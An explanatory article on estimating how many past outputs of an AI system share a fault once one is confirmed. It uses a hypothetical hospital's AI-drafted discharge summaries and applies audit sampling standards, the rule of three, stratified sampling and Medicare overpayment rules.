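# Estimating how far an AI failure extends after the first bad output is found

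## What one bad output does and does not tell you

When an organization confirms that an AI system produced a faulty output, it has to find out how many of the system's earlier outputs have the same fault, when the fault began and whom it reached. Long before AI, auditors faced the same problem when they found a false invoice, as did blood banks when they learned that a past donor carried a virus. AI mostly adds volume, since a single system can write more documents in a year than its owner could reread in several.

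Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, which family doctors read to learn what happened to a patient on the ward and what should happen next. Some hospitals already do this. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* describes a system in live use in an emergency department, where the share of completed discharge summaries rose from 92.7% to 98.0% between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The imagined hospital now confirms that one summary left out a penicillin allergy that was clearly stated in the patient's record. The system had drafted 240,000 summaries before that one.

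The summary with the missing allergy is the *index failure*, the first confirmed bad output, which sets off the investigation. It proves that the fault can happen but gives very little information about how often it does.

### Boundary, number and harm

The extent of a failure can mean its *boundary*, which is the range of dates, versions, users or input types within which the fault lies. For example, the trouble may have started with a model update in March, or it may affect only patients whose allergies are recorded in a scanned letter. Extent can also mean the number of bad outputs inside that boundary, or the people affected: who received a bad summary, who acted on it, and how badly it hurt them. Logs and experiments are the main evidence for a boundary, and samples are good for estimating the number of bad outputs. Finding the people usually means tracing them one at a time.

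The number of bad outputs may be a poor guide to the amount of harm they do. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics and found actively harmful recommendations from the AI in 115 of them. Clinicians kept some of these recommendations out of the final documentation, but 67 appeared there. Errors also vary in severity. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found that 47% of summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, omitted relevant clinical information. Yet the mean score for potential harm across errors was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors reached the level of possible permanent harm or worse. A hospital with such figures would badly mislead its patients about the danger if it announced only that "47% of our summaries are faulty". A low error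 rate can mislead too, because even if only a dozen of 240,000 summaries omit an allergy, one of those omissions could kill a patient.

### How the first failure came to light

Somebody found the index failure by some route, and the route affects what it can show about the rest.

The first bad output often comes to light through a complaint. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reported on a patient who consented to AI transcription of her appointment and then read a false claim about her drug use in a medical letter. A patient is much more likely to notice a false claim like that than a missing allergy, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to object to. Public records of AI incidents are skewed in a similar way. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its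 sources favor acute, legally visible and alarming events over harms that build up slowly.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes the tendency to report, the amount of use, and the frequency of harm per use. The same three factors affect what a single complaint implies. One complaint suggests about two bad summaries if half of missing allergies lead to a complaint, but about a hundred if only one in a hundred does. The hospital doesn't know which rate is closer to the truth, and the rate may change over time. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, described an assistant that went from a pilot with 28 physicians to 1,028 users across a hospital. The volume of feedback fell after the pilot, which they took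 as a sign that people stop volunteering reports once a tool becomes routine. A year with few complaints before the index failure is therefore weak evidence that there were few bad summaries.

Formal reporting systems work somewhat better than waiting for letters, but still not well. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded harm events that its own reviewers had identified among Medicare patients. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that the hospitals had missed half of them, and that in many cases staff had not thought of the event as harm.

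Sometimes a doctor opens an old summary for another reason and happens to see the gap. Of the usual ways a bad output is found, this is the closest to a random draw, but it's still not very close, because doctors reopen the summaries of patients who come back, and those patients tend to be sicker, with longer records and more drugs. Nobody knows how many summaries doctors opened without noticing anything, so these chance finds can't be used to calculate an error rate.

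Clinician review filters the errors further, because a clinician has usually read and signed the summary before anyone finds a problem in it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department in which clinicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions from AI drafts but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. The signed documents therefore had a different mix of errors from the drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, against 0.69 for drafts they discarded, but several kinds of omission were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The difference in omissions is weak evidence, because clinicians used only 132 drafts and a rise of one percentage point is only one or two drafts. The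 trial found a larger difference, but it also rests on small counts from one center. Both results fit the expectation that hard-to-see errors are the ones that get through review.

Targeted checking tends to overestimate how far a failure extends. Suppose a pharmacist, already worried, pulls 20 summaries of patients with several drug allergies and finds one with an allergy missing. Applying that 5% rate to all 240,000 summaries gives 12,000 with the fault. That estimate is probably too high, because the pharmacist checked where the fault was most likely to be, and many of the other patients have no drug allergy to omit.

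For these reasons, the hospital has to keep the index failure out of any random sample it uses to estimate the failure rate. If reviewers check 30 other summaries, find nothing wrong and then add the index failure, they have 1 bad output in 31, or 3.2%, which scales up to about 7,700 bad summaries. If they check 300 and do the same, they have 1 in 301, which scales up to about 800. The estimate changes tenfold only because the reviewers read more summaries. The hospital should draw the sample from the other 240,000 summaries and add the known failure to the final count as one. It should do the same with any further failures that arrive by complaint while the work is under way.

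The index failure also doesn't show that the AI is worse than the doctors who used to write the summaries. The evidence on that is mixed. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a blinded comparison on 1,294 hospital stays, in which doctors approved 92% of AI-generated summaries with only minor changes and 70% of clinician-written ones. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs at a Dutch hospital. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's, and the AI's were less complete. One missing allergy isn't enough to resolve this disagreement, and the older files may well contain a similar omission by a doctor.

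### What to write down before counting

A hospital that wants to estimate a failure rate must first define which outputs the rate covers. The *population* is all past outputs that could have the fault, here 240,000 summaries until someone can justify a narrower boundary. The *sampling frame* is the list reviewers draw from, which often differs from the population. A list of signed summaries leaves out the drafts that doctors printed but never signed, and an export from the current records system may leave out a ward that was on another system until last spring. A sample from the list, however large, provides no information about outputs missing from it.

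Reviewers also need a *defect definition*, a written rule for deciding whether another output has the same fault. "Left out a drug allergy" is too vague, because two reviewers could disagree about whether it covers a summary that mentions the allergy in the third paragraph but not in the allergy field, a summary that omits an allergy the record marks as doubtful, or a summary that invents an allergy. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes (tools that write up a consultation from its audio or transcript) produced from 142 consultations. Failures in allergy and medication information formed the largest cluster, and they included both omissions and inventions. Some notes left out an allergy status that the patient had given. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded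 a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on the rule for what counts as a failure. Fox and colleagues had AI reviewers recheck the candidate errors in a fifth of the notes, using the same model, evidence and settings, and changed only the instruction about how strict to be. The strict instruction upheld 9.3% of the candidates and the lenient one 79.0%. Across the standards they tried, the share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%. The rejected candidates were mostly real flaws that fell short of the standard, rather than the result of careless reviewing. A physician on the team checked 21 findings that the strict panel had upheld and nine that it had rejected, without knowing which were which, and judged 20 of the 21 and all nine of the others to be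 real failures.

Human reviewers disagree too. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two board-certified clinicians reviewed the same 250 possible omissions in AI-written hospital summaries. At least one of them called 141 of these clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71, about half of the 141. A rule confined to drug allergies should leave less room for judgment than "clinically meaningful" does. The hospital will still need to settle the hard cases in writing before the count begins, because changing the rule halfway through would mean judging the two halves of the sample by different standards.

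The last choice is the *confidence level*, usually 95%. The *upper bound* is the highest error rate still compatible with the sample at that level. If a 95% method were used repeatedly on fresh random samples, its upper bound would fall below the true error rate no more than 5% of the time.

### The arithmetic of a clean sample

Say the hospital draws *n* summaries at random and every one is good. If the true rate of bad outputs is *p*, each draw has a chance of 1 − *p* of being good, and the chance that all *n* are good is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is high, a clean sample would be a freak event. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have a chance of exactly 5%:

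(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, so the bound is very nearly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand for the rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting zero complications in series of more than 30 patients.

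| Outputs checked, all good | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* | Bad outputs still possible among 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | about 19,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | about 5,900 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | about 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | about 600 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.1% | about 200 |

Three hundred clean summaries in a row feel like strong reassurance. They leave room for a rate of about 1%, which is some 2,000 bad outputs in a population of 200,000 and nearly 2,400 in the hospital's 240,000. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, reviewers must check about 2,995 and find nothing, ten times the work for a tenth of the rate. A single bad summary among the 300 would lift the bound to about 1.6%. (The hospital also can't keep drawing until it likes the answer, because repeated looks at the data call for a different formula.)

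Readers easily mistake the bound, which is an upper limit, for an estimate. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, which 167 patients took without a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Nobody who knew about the old agent would have expected a risk that high. When they combined the data from the 167 patients with a reasonable prior centered on the old agent's risk, they found a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.11%. The hospital could likewise build a prior from earlier audits of its summaries, if it has any. But the index failure is a reason to doubt its earlier beliefs, so the plain bound is probably safer to publish.

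A high estimate of an error rate is not always the cautious one, either. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive in an experimental screening program after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, which would put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. A best estimate of the rate, informed by medical experts' knowledge of the test, put the chance at 5.3%. Anyone who used the "conservative" rate would have taken the positive result less seriously. Likewise, if a hospital uses software to flag suspect summaries and assumes the highest false-alarm rate compatible with its tests, it will be too quick to dismiss the flags.

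All of this assumes that the summaries the reviewers passed are good. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was. Missing allergies are hard to detect because automated reviewers are better at checking what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks, as the title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) indicates.

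### When the population is small

The formula above assumes an endless supply of summaries, which is harmless when sampling 300 out of 240,000. But suppose the hospital finds good evidence that the fault is confined to the 1,000 summaries from a single week. Each good summary that a reviewer sets aside then noticeably raises the share of bad ones among the rest, so the sample can be smaller. *Missing data as data* gives an everyday example of the same intuition. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglary, that is much better evidence that the city has no burglaries than the same report from 10% of them.

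If 10 of the 1,000 summaries are bad, reviewers must check 258 to have at least a 95% chance of finding one. That leaves 742 unread, so the chance that a given bad summary is unread is 742/1,000. If it is, the chance that a second is also unread is 741/999, and so on down to 733/991 for the tenth. The product of these ten fractions, 0.0498, is the chance that reviewers miss all ten. With 257 checked, that chance is 0.0505, slightly more than 5%. If the supply of summaries were endless and 1% were bad, reviewers would need to check 299.

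Sampling saves less work as the number of bad outputs falls. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad summary among 1,000, reviewers must check 950 of them. Sampling is therefore a poor way to show that a fault is absent, though it works well for showing that the fault is uncommon. If the hospital cannot tolerate one more missing allergy, it needs a *complete review*, in which someone checks every output inside the boundary.

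### Faults that come in clusters

Software errors tend to cluster. A bad update affects every summary written until someone reverses it, and a badly scanned letter affects every summary that draws on it. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, all 18 findings of a note assigning a family illness to the wrong relative came from one consultation. The 111 allergy and medication findings came from 33 consultations and amounted to about 47 distinct errors. Clustering also makes counts of public incidents less reliable because, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes, one product can generate many incidents.

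Clumping distorts the estimate most when reviewers also sample in clumps. Suppose they choose 30 days at random and read 10 summaries from each. If all 300 are good, the rule of three appears to give an upper bound of 1%. But if each day's summaries are either all bad or all good, the nine extra summaries from each day add no information. The reviewers have checked only 30 days, and the bound is 9.5%.

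Most cases lie somewhere in between. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of outputs taken from each cluster and ρ (rho) measures how alike the outputs within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With 10 summaries a day and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 summaries are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.9%. Fox and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole consultations, because notes from one consultation share a transcript. They estimated that 31.3% of notes contained a failure, with an interval from 27.0% to 35.6%. Treating the notes as independent would have given 27.6% to 35.3%. The difference is mild, roughly equivalent to reducing the sample from 565 notes to 450. A fault that switches on and off with a software version would reduce the effective sample size far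 more.

Drawing each summary separately and at random from the whole list removes this difficulty. The rule of three then holds however the faults are arranged, but only for the overall rate. Suppose one outpatient clinic produced 2,000 of the 240,000 summaries, and all of them omit the patient's allergies. A random sample of 300 would contain two or three of the clinic's summaries on average, and about 8% of the time it would contain none. The hospital would then correctly report that its overall error rate was unlikely to exceed 1%, without having detected the clinic's failure. If reviewers have any reason to suspect the clinic, they should sample it separately. Finding no errors in 300 of its 2,000 summaries would make it unlikely that more than 18 were bad.

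## Audit sampling in company accounts and Medicare claims

Company auditors can't read every invoice, just as the hospital can't reread every summary. Professional standards govern how they draw a sample and what they must do when it contains an error. In many countries auditors follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530, which national regulators issue in their own editions. The UK edition is the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), and the Irish one is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). One paragraph of that standard changes on December 15, 2026, but the sampling method doesn't. Other American audits follow AU-C 530, which, according to O'Reilly's *AU 350*, made no significant change to the earlier American rules.

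### Choosing a sample size

Auditors use samples to test a company's controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment, by estimating how often the company fails to follow them. They also use samples to test the recorded amounts, by estimating the total error in money. Estimating how many summaries omit an allergy is closer to testing a control.

Before drawing a sample, the auditor sets a *tolerable rate*, the highest error rate that would leave the rest of the audit plan unchanged. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less when the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests support the same conclusion. The auditor also estimates the *expected rate* from earlier audits or a quick look at a few items. The sample must be large enough to keep the upper bound below the tolerable rate if errors occur at the expected rate.

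These are the sample sizes needed for 95% confidence:

| Bad items the plan allows for | Tolerable rate of 5% | Tolerable rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The top row is *discovery sampling*. The auditor plans for no errors and chooses a sample just large enough that at least one error would very probably appear if the true rate were at or above the tolerable rate. This calculation uses the clean-sample bound in reverse, starting with the rate and solving for the sample size. A discovery sample takes little work, but it gives only a rough idea of the rate once an error appears.

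Large audit firms mostly plan their tests of controls this way. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six of these firms and found that the firms typically planned for zero errors, with settings that implied samples of 22 to 59 items. The 22-item sample comes from a tolerable error rate of 10% and a confidence level of 90%.

The hospital shouldn't copy these numbers. Auditors can accept small samples because they have other evidence about the same accounts, such as confirmations from customers or comparisons with last year. For tests of amounts, one firm in the survey would accept a confidence level of only 30% when its other evidence was strong. A hospital with one confirmed missing allergy and no other checks has much less evidence. It also has a reason to expect more bad summaries, so a plan that allows for one or two makes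 more sense than one that fails at the first.

The hospital would also need a reason for its tolerable rate. An auditor bases that rate on how much error could mislead someone who reads the accounts. The hospital would have to decide how many missing allergies it is willing to leave unfound among 240,000 summaries. If it accepts 24, the tolerable rate is 0.01%, and reviewers would have to check 29,956 summaries and find no missing allergies. If it accepts none, they would have to check all 240,000.

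### When the sample contains an error

The PCAOB gives the example of a sample of 60 with a tolerable error rate of 5%. If the auditor finds no errors, the risk that the true rate is above 5% is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more, they may conclude that the risk is too high. The example doesn't cover a single error, where the upper bound on the true rate is 7.7% and the auditor has to use judgment.

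Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allowed an auditor who had found one error to double the sample and accept the control if no further error appeared. A respondent at another firm preferred not to, because more errors would probably turn up. Doubling the sample once only slightly raises the risk of accepting a bad control. If the true error rate is 5%, a single sample of 59 wrongly passes the control 4.8% of the time, and the option of a second 59 raises that to 5.6%. Extending the sample repeatedly until the result looks good raises the risk much more, and requires a stopping rule of the kind that election auditors use.

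If the paperwork for a sampled item is missing and no other suitable check is possible, ISA 530 requires the auditor to count the item as an error. This rule matters for AI systems whose owners didn't keep the inputs. Suppose reviewers draw 300 summaries, find 294 good and can't judge the other six because the source records are gone. If they drop the six, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. If they count all six as bad, it is 3.9%. The hospital could reasonably publish both figures, but it shouldn't publish only the first, because the fault that lost the records may also have left allergies out of the summaries.

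### From the sample to the whole

*Projection* means scaling the errors in a sample up to the population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 items, every twentieth in a list of 1,000, and finds that together they overstate the company's assets by $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the list, so the projected error is $60,000. The auditor adds any errors found in items checked individually outside the sample, and compares the total with the largest error acceptable in the audit. A total just under that limit isn't reassuring, because another sample might easily have produced a total above it.

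Projection works only if the sample resembles the population. *Audit Sampling* (2017), a guide from the American accountants' institute (AICPA), says a representative sample's results should match, at the stated level of risk, what the auditor would have found by checking every item in the same way. IAASA rules out block selection, which takes a run of neighboring items, for most purposes because such items tend to be alike. A hospital that reads all of last Tuesday's summaries therefore learns mainly about that day's summaries.

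A sample can also miss the fault because of the list it is drawn from. An auditor looking for unrecorded debts has to start from something like later payments, where the missing debts would show up, because a sample of recorded debts can't include them. Similarly, reviewers looking for missing allergies should start from the patients whose records contain an allergy and then check what the summaries left out. If they sampled only from summaries that mention penicillin, they would never see the fault.

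### Sampling by group

Reviewers who start from the records can also see where the fault is most likely to be. Suppose 40,000 of the 240,000 summaries are for patients with a drug allergy listed in the allergy field of their record, and the other 200,000 are not. Auditors would sample each group separately. If reviewers check 300 summaries from the first group and find none bad, probably no more than about 400 in that group are bad. If they had drawn the 300 from all 240,000 summaries and found none bad, there could still be nearly 2,400 bad ones.

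The second group still needs some attention, because an allergy may appear only in a scanned letter. Suppose reviewers check 300 summaries from the first group and find six bad, then check 200 from the second and find one. They must project each result only to its own group:

- First group: 6/300 × 40,000 = 800 bad summaries
- Second group: 1/200 × 200,000 = 1,000 bad summaries

The estimated total is 1,800. Pooling the samples would give a rate of 7 in 500, which scales up to 3,360. That figure is far too high because reviewers deliberately took most of their sample from the group where errors are common.

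More than half of the estimated total comes from a single bad summary in the second group, which is weak evidence. The upper bound for that group alone is about 4,700. Reviewers who want a better estimate should spend their next day on that group, even though the first group's error rate is four times as high.

### Sampling in proportion to value

An error in a large invoice can matter more than errors in a hundred small ones, so auditors often give large invoices a better chance of being selected. In *monetary-unit sampling*, the dominant method among the firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues, the auditor treats every euro in the account as a separate item and draws a sample of euros.

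*Isolating and correcting errors while auditing accounts* (Hendriks, Kraaikamp and colleagues, 2004) gives a small example. An auditor samples 100 individual euros from an account of €1 million, so each sampled euro represents €10,000, which auditors call the *interval*. One way to draw the sample is to line up all the invoices end to end, choose a random euro among the first 10,000, and take every 10,000th euro after it. The auditor checks the invoices that contain those euros. An invoice for €10,000 or more is certain to be checked, while an invoice for €500 has a 1 in 20 chance.

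The 95% upper bound on the total error is a multiple of the interval:

| Bad euros in the sample | Multiple | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | €30,000 |
| 1 | 4.75 | €47,500 |
| 2 | 6.3 | €63,000 |

The auditor in the example can tolerate an error of 4%, or €40,000. The auditor can therefore approve the account if the sample is clean, but not if it contains even one bad euro.

The table treats each euro as either good or bad, but many invoices are only partly wrong. If an invoice for €2,000 should have been for €1,500, a quarter of its value is wrong, and the projected error is a quarter of the interval, or €2,500. A widely used method for the upper bound starts with the €30,000 for a clean sample and adds a quarter of the €17,500 that a completely bad euro would have added, giving €34,375, which is under the limit. The method is named after Kenneth Stringer. According to the National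 Academies, he studied how his accounting firm could use statistical sampling and presented some of his results to statisticians in 1963. Ordinary formulas worked poorly on audit samples because these often contain few errors or none, which leaves very little data for estimating how much the errors vary.

### Replacing money with harm

The hospital cares about harm more than about the number of bad summaries, so it might want to use the same method with harm in place of euros. It could give each summary a score for how much damage a missing allergy would do. Suppose it splits the 40,000 patients with a recorded allergy into those who have had a severe reaction and the rest:

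| Patients | Summaries | Score each | Total score | Expected share of 300 draws | Share in a plain random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe past reaction | 4,000 | 100 | 400,000 | 125 | 5 |
| Other recorded allergy | 36,000 | 10 | 360,000 | 112 or 113 | 45 |
| No recorded allergy | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 62 or 63 | 250 |

The total is 960,000 points, so with 300 draws the interval is 3,200 points. If every summary drawn is good, the upper bound is three intervals, or 9,600 points. That could mean 96 bad summaries among the patients with severe reactions, 960 among those with other allergies, or some mixture. A plain random sample would have included only about five patients with severe reactions, so the hospital would have learned almost nothing about them.

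The method works well apart from the scores. Invoice amounts come from a ledger, but there is no equivalent record of harm, so someone at the hospital had to choose the values 100, 10 and 1. A colleague who scored a severe reaction at 1,000 would draw a different sample and get a different bound, and neither could check the total against a bank statement. Nobody outside the hospital could interpret a bound of "at most 9,600 points of harm". The hospital can still use the scores to guide its sampling, provided it fixes them before drawing the sample.

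The multiple of three also depends on each item's error having an upper limit. When a company overstates the value of a real asset, the error can't exceed the amount it recorded, but an error in a summary has no such limit. A patient with a mild rash on record may have a fatal reaction next time, and the score of 10 would then have been far too low.

Low scores can also keep the worst cases out of the sample. In an audit, sampling by value is poor at catching items the company has understated, because a smaller amount means a smaller chance of selection. In the hospital, a patient whose severe allergy appears only in a scanned letter gets a score of 1, so that patient's summary is among the least likely to be drawn even though it is among the most likely to have the fault.

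Finally, harms can't be added together as easily as money. Ten errors of €100 cost the same as one of €1,000, but few people would accept that ten rashes are as bad as one case of anaphylaxis just because their scores add up to the same total. It's probably better to use the scores only to form groups, sample each group separately and report a count for each, such as "no more than about 96 patients with severe allergies", which a doctor can understand and act on.

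### Calling an error a one-off

When an auditor finds an error, the company often explains it as a one-off, for example because a temporary clerk made the entry or the supplier was a special case. If the auditor accepts the explanation and leaves the error out of the projection, the estimated error for the whole account falls, sometimes to zero.

ISA 530 allows this only in "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must obtain a high degree of certainty that the error, which the standard calls an *anomaly*, isn't representative of the population. This requires additional work to gather evidence that the error doesn't affect the remaining items. If the company hasn't corrected the anomaly, the auditor still adds it to the final total. AS 2315 contains no exception for anomalies, and under the PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010) the auditor can't assume that an error or a fraud happened only once.

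Practice has been looser than the standards. Among the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed, one banned the isolation of errors, while another let audit teams do it without consulting anyone outside the team. *The Effect of Containment Information and Error Frequency* (Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, 1994) describes an earlier suggestion that auditors isolate errors too readily because they know so many details about each error that it starts to look unique. More recently, Durney, Elder and Glover found in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling* that auditors came closer to following the standards than previous research had reported.

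The same temptation arises with AI. After a week of work, the hospital's investigators will know that the index patient arrived at night, had a hyphenated surname and had changed family doctors twice. They could use any of these facts to explain the failure as a one-off. But the same model, probably with the same instructions, wrote thousands of other summaries, and whatever made it omit one allergy could have made it omit others. A company that calls an AI error isolated is making a claim about outputs that, in most cases, nobody has checked. The auditors' presumption rightly puts the burden of proof on the company.

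Sometimes a company can meet that burden. Suppose the logs show that the link to the allergy database failed for eleven minutes one evening, and that the system wrote the index summary and 13 others during the outage. The hospital would need to confirm that the model received no allergy data for the index patient, and then search the rest of the logs for similar outages. It should also read the other 13 summaries and a random sample of summaries written outside the outage. If an allergy is missing from any summary in that sample, the outage doesn't explain everything. Without records like these, the hospital probably couldn't reach a high degree of certainty.

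The index failure still stays out of the random sample, so the rule on anomalies applies most directly to the bad summaries in the sample, which reviewers may be tempted to explain away.

Hendriks and colleagues calculated how much damage such explanations can do. Staff at the Netherlands Court of Audit had brought them a long-running dispute with government audit departments over the practice. In their example, the one bad euro is in a personnel item, and errors of this kind can't occur in the materials items. The auditor checks all €200,000 of personnel costs and finds €5,000 of error. The materials part of the sample was clean, which gives an upper bound of €30,000 on the error there. The total is €35,000, so the auditor can now approve an account that had previously failed.

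This approach is nearly reasonable with only two groups and a modest sample, where the calculated chance of approving an account with too much error stayed below 5%. The chance rose steeply with more groups. It was 59% when the auditor divided the account into 17 groups and the true error was 5% against a limit of 4%.

In the extreme case, the auditor treats every error as unique. Suppose an account has 1,000 items of €1,000 each, and 11% of every item is wrong, so the true error is €110,000. In a sample of 100 euros, about 11 are bad. The auditor examines those 11 items fully, finds €1,210 of error, and treats each as a special case. The other 89 sampled euros are clean, which gives an upper bound of about €33,300 on the error in the rest of the account. The total of roughly €34,500 is below the €40,000 limit, so the auditor approves an account with nearly three times the tolerable error.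 Hendriks and colleagues found that the auditor approves such an account almost every time. The chance of approval doesn't drop below 5% until more than 24% of the account is wrong.

The opposing argument is that if an error can't recur, projecting it makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample, and leaving it out can bring the estimate closer to the truth on average, even though it is then biased downward. That is correct, but it depends on knowing that the error can't recur. As Burgstahler and Jiambalvo argued in 1986, auditors can seldom rule out other errors that are just as unusual in different ways. Their argument seems the stronger one for AI systems, which can fail in many odd ways.

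When several errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, ISA 530 allows the auditor to identify every item with that feature and check those too. An AI owner should do the same when errors share a software version or a document type. The owner should then take a new random sample from everything outside the suspect group. The old sample suggested the group's boundary, so it can't also serve as independent evidence that the boundary is right.

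### Medicare's duty to look for related errors

American law makes a similar presumption about payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and some disabled people. A hospital or doctor who discovers one overpayment must also look for others. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Reporting and Returning of Overpayments* (2016), gives the provider 60 days to report and return an overpayment after identifying it. Under an amendment that applies from 2025, the provider can pause that deadline by conducting a timely, good-faith investigation into whether the "same or similar cause or reason" led to other overpayments. The pause ends when the provider finishes the investigation and calculates the total, or 180 days after it identified the first overpayment, whichever comes sooner.

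The duty reaches back six years from the date the provider received the money. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had proposed a ten-year period before it issued the original rule, *Medicare Program; Reporting and Returning of Overpayments* (2016). According to the law firm Taft's *CMS Finalizes a (Slightly) Relaxed Overpayment Report and Return Rule*, the six-year period matches the usual time limit for lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against fraudulent billing.

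The amendment changed when the 60 days begin. The law firm Benesch explains that under the 2016 version, they began once the provider had used "reasonable diligence" to investigate and work out the amount. If a provider received credible information and failed to investigate, the 60 days ran from the day it received the information. Now they begin when the provider knows about the overpayment, or shows deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of it. Ordinary negligence is no longer enough, as the National Law Review points out. The new rule is easier on careless providers, but it gives those who know about an overpayment a fixed date by which the pause must end.

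An organization with a faulty AI system could borrow much of this approach. A single confirmed error is enough to start a search. The Rheumatologist, a magazine for specialists, told its readers in connection with the 2016 rule that one overpaid claim might mean they had to review more charts. Reviewers then search by the cause of the error, which is usually a better guide than the type of patient or the size of the bill. They also have a deadline, without which an investigation can drag on for years.

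The numbers transfer less well. Six years is a legal time limit, unrelated to when a fault began. The hospital should take its boundary from its logs and software history. A period of 180 days may be acceptable when only a refund is at stake, but a patient with an unrecorded penicillin allergy could receive penicillin tomorrow. The hospital should warn the patients it can already identify while the count continues.

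### A small review that triggers a larger one

Under the current rule, a provider may calculate what it owes from a statistical sample instead of checking every claim, provided that its report describes the method. In 2016, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, CMS likewise described sampling and extrapolation (Medicare's usual word for projection) as appropriate parts of an investigation. CMS also refused to set a minimum amount below which providers could ignore an overpayment, because it thought they would abuse such a minimum.

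The health department's inspector general has used two-stage sampling. Providers that settle fraud allegations often sign an integrity agreement, under which an outside reviewer checks their claims. In a two-stage review, the reviewer starts with a small *discovery sample* and draws a larger sample to estimate the total overpayment only if the error rate in the first reaches the agreement's threshold.

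This saves a lot of work when most providers bill correctly, but a small first stage is weak against rare errors. Imagine a hospital that checks 60 AI summaries and goes on to a larger sample only if at least one is bad:

| True rate of bad summaries | Bad summaries among 240,000 | Chance that the first stage triggers the second |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 2,400 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 240 | 6% |

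With 240 missing allergies in its files, the hospital would close the investigation 94 times out of 100. That might be tolerable for a billing error, since small totals cost little. For a dangerous fault, investigators should use the first stage to get a rough idea of the rate and find problems with the defect definition, so that they can plan the second stage. They should run the second stage whatever the first one finds, because the index failure is already enough reason to do so.

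### The argument over extrapolation

Providers dislike extrapolation, for some good reasons. An auditor who samples 100 claims out of 10,000 multiplies every error by 100, so one disputed judgment about a $300 claim becomes a demand for $30,000. RACmonitor's *CMS Revises and Details Extrapolation Rules* complains of auditors who apply the error rate from a small sample to what is generally three years of claims. The Federal Bar Association's *CMS Makes Significant Changes in Statistical Sampling Methodology* (2019) refers to the "punitive effects" of the practice. It welcomes new CMS instructions that told audit contractors to extrapolate only when a provider had a sustained or high level of error, or when attempts to educate the provider had failed. A sample error rate of 50% or more was one way to meet the first test.

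The main reply is that refusing to extrapolate also requires a much less believable assumption. If 10 of 100 claims chosen at random from 10,000 are wrong, a provider that repays only those 10 is assuming that the other 9,900 are all correct. Checking every claim would be fairer than extrapolating, but it could cost more than the overpayment, and the provider might have to pay for it.

The auditor can also remove some of the unfairness by allowing for the uncertainty. With 10 bad claims in 100, the best estimate for the population is 1,000, with a 95% lower bound of about 550 and an upper bound of about 1,640. An auditor who demands repayment for only 550 gives the provider the benefit of the doubt, and a provider who thinks even that is too high can pay for a larger sample. When the purpose is to protect patients, they should get the benefit of the doubt instead, so a hospital deciding how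 many staff it needs to find and warn them should plan for 1,640.

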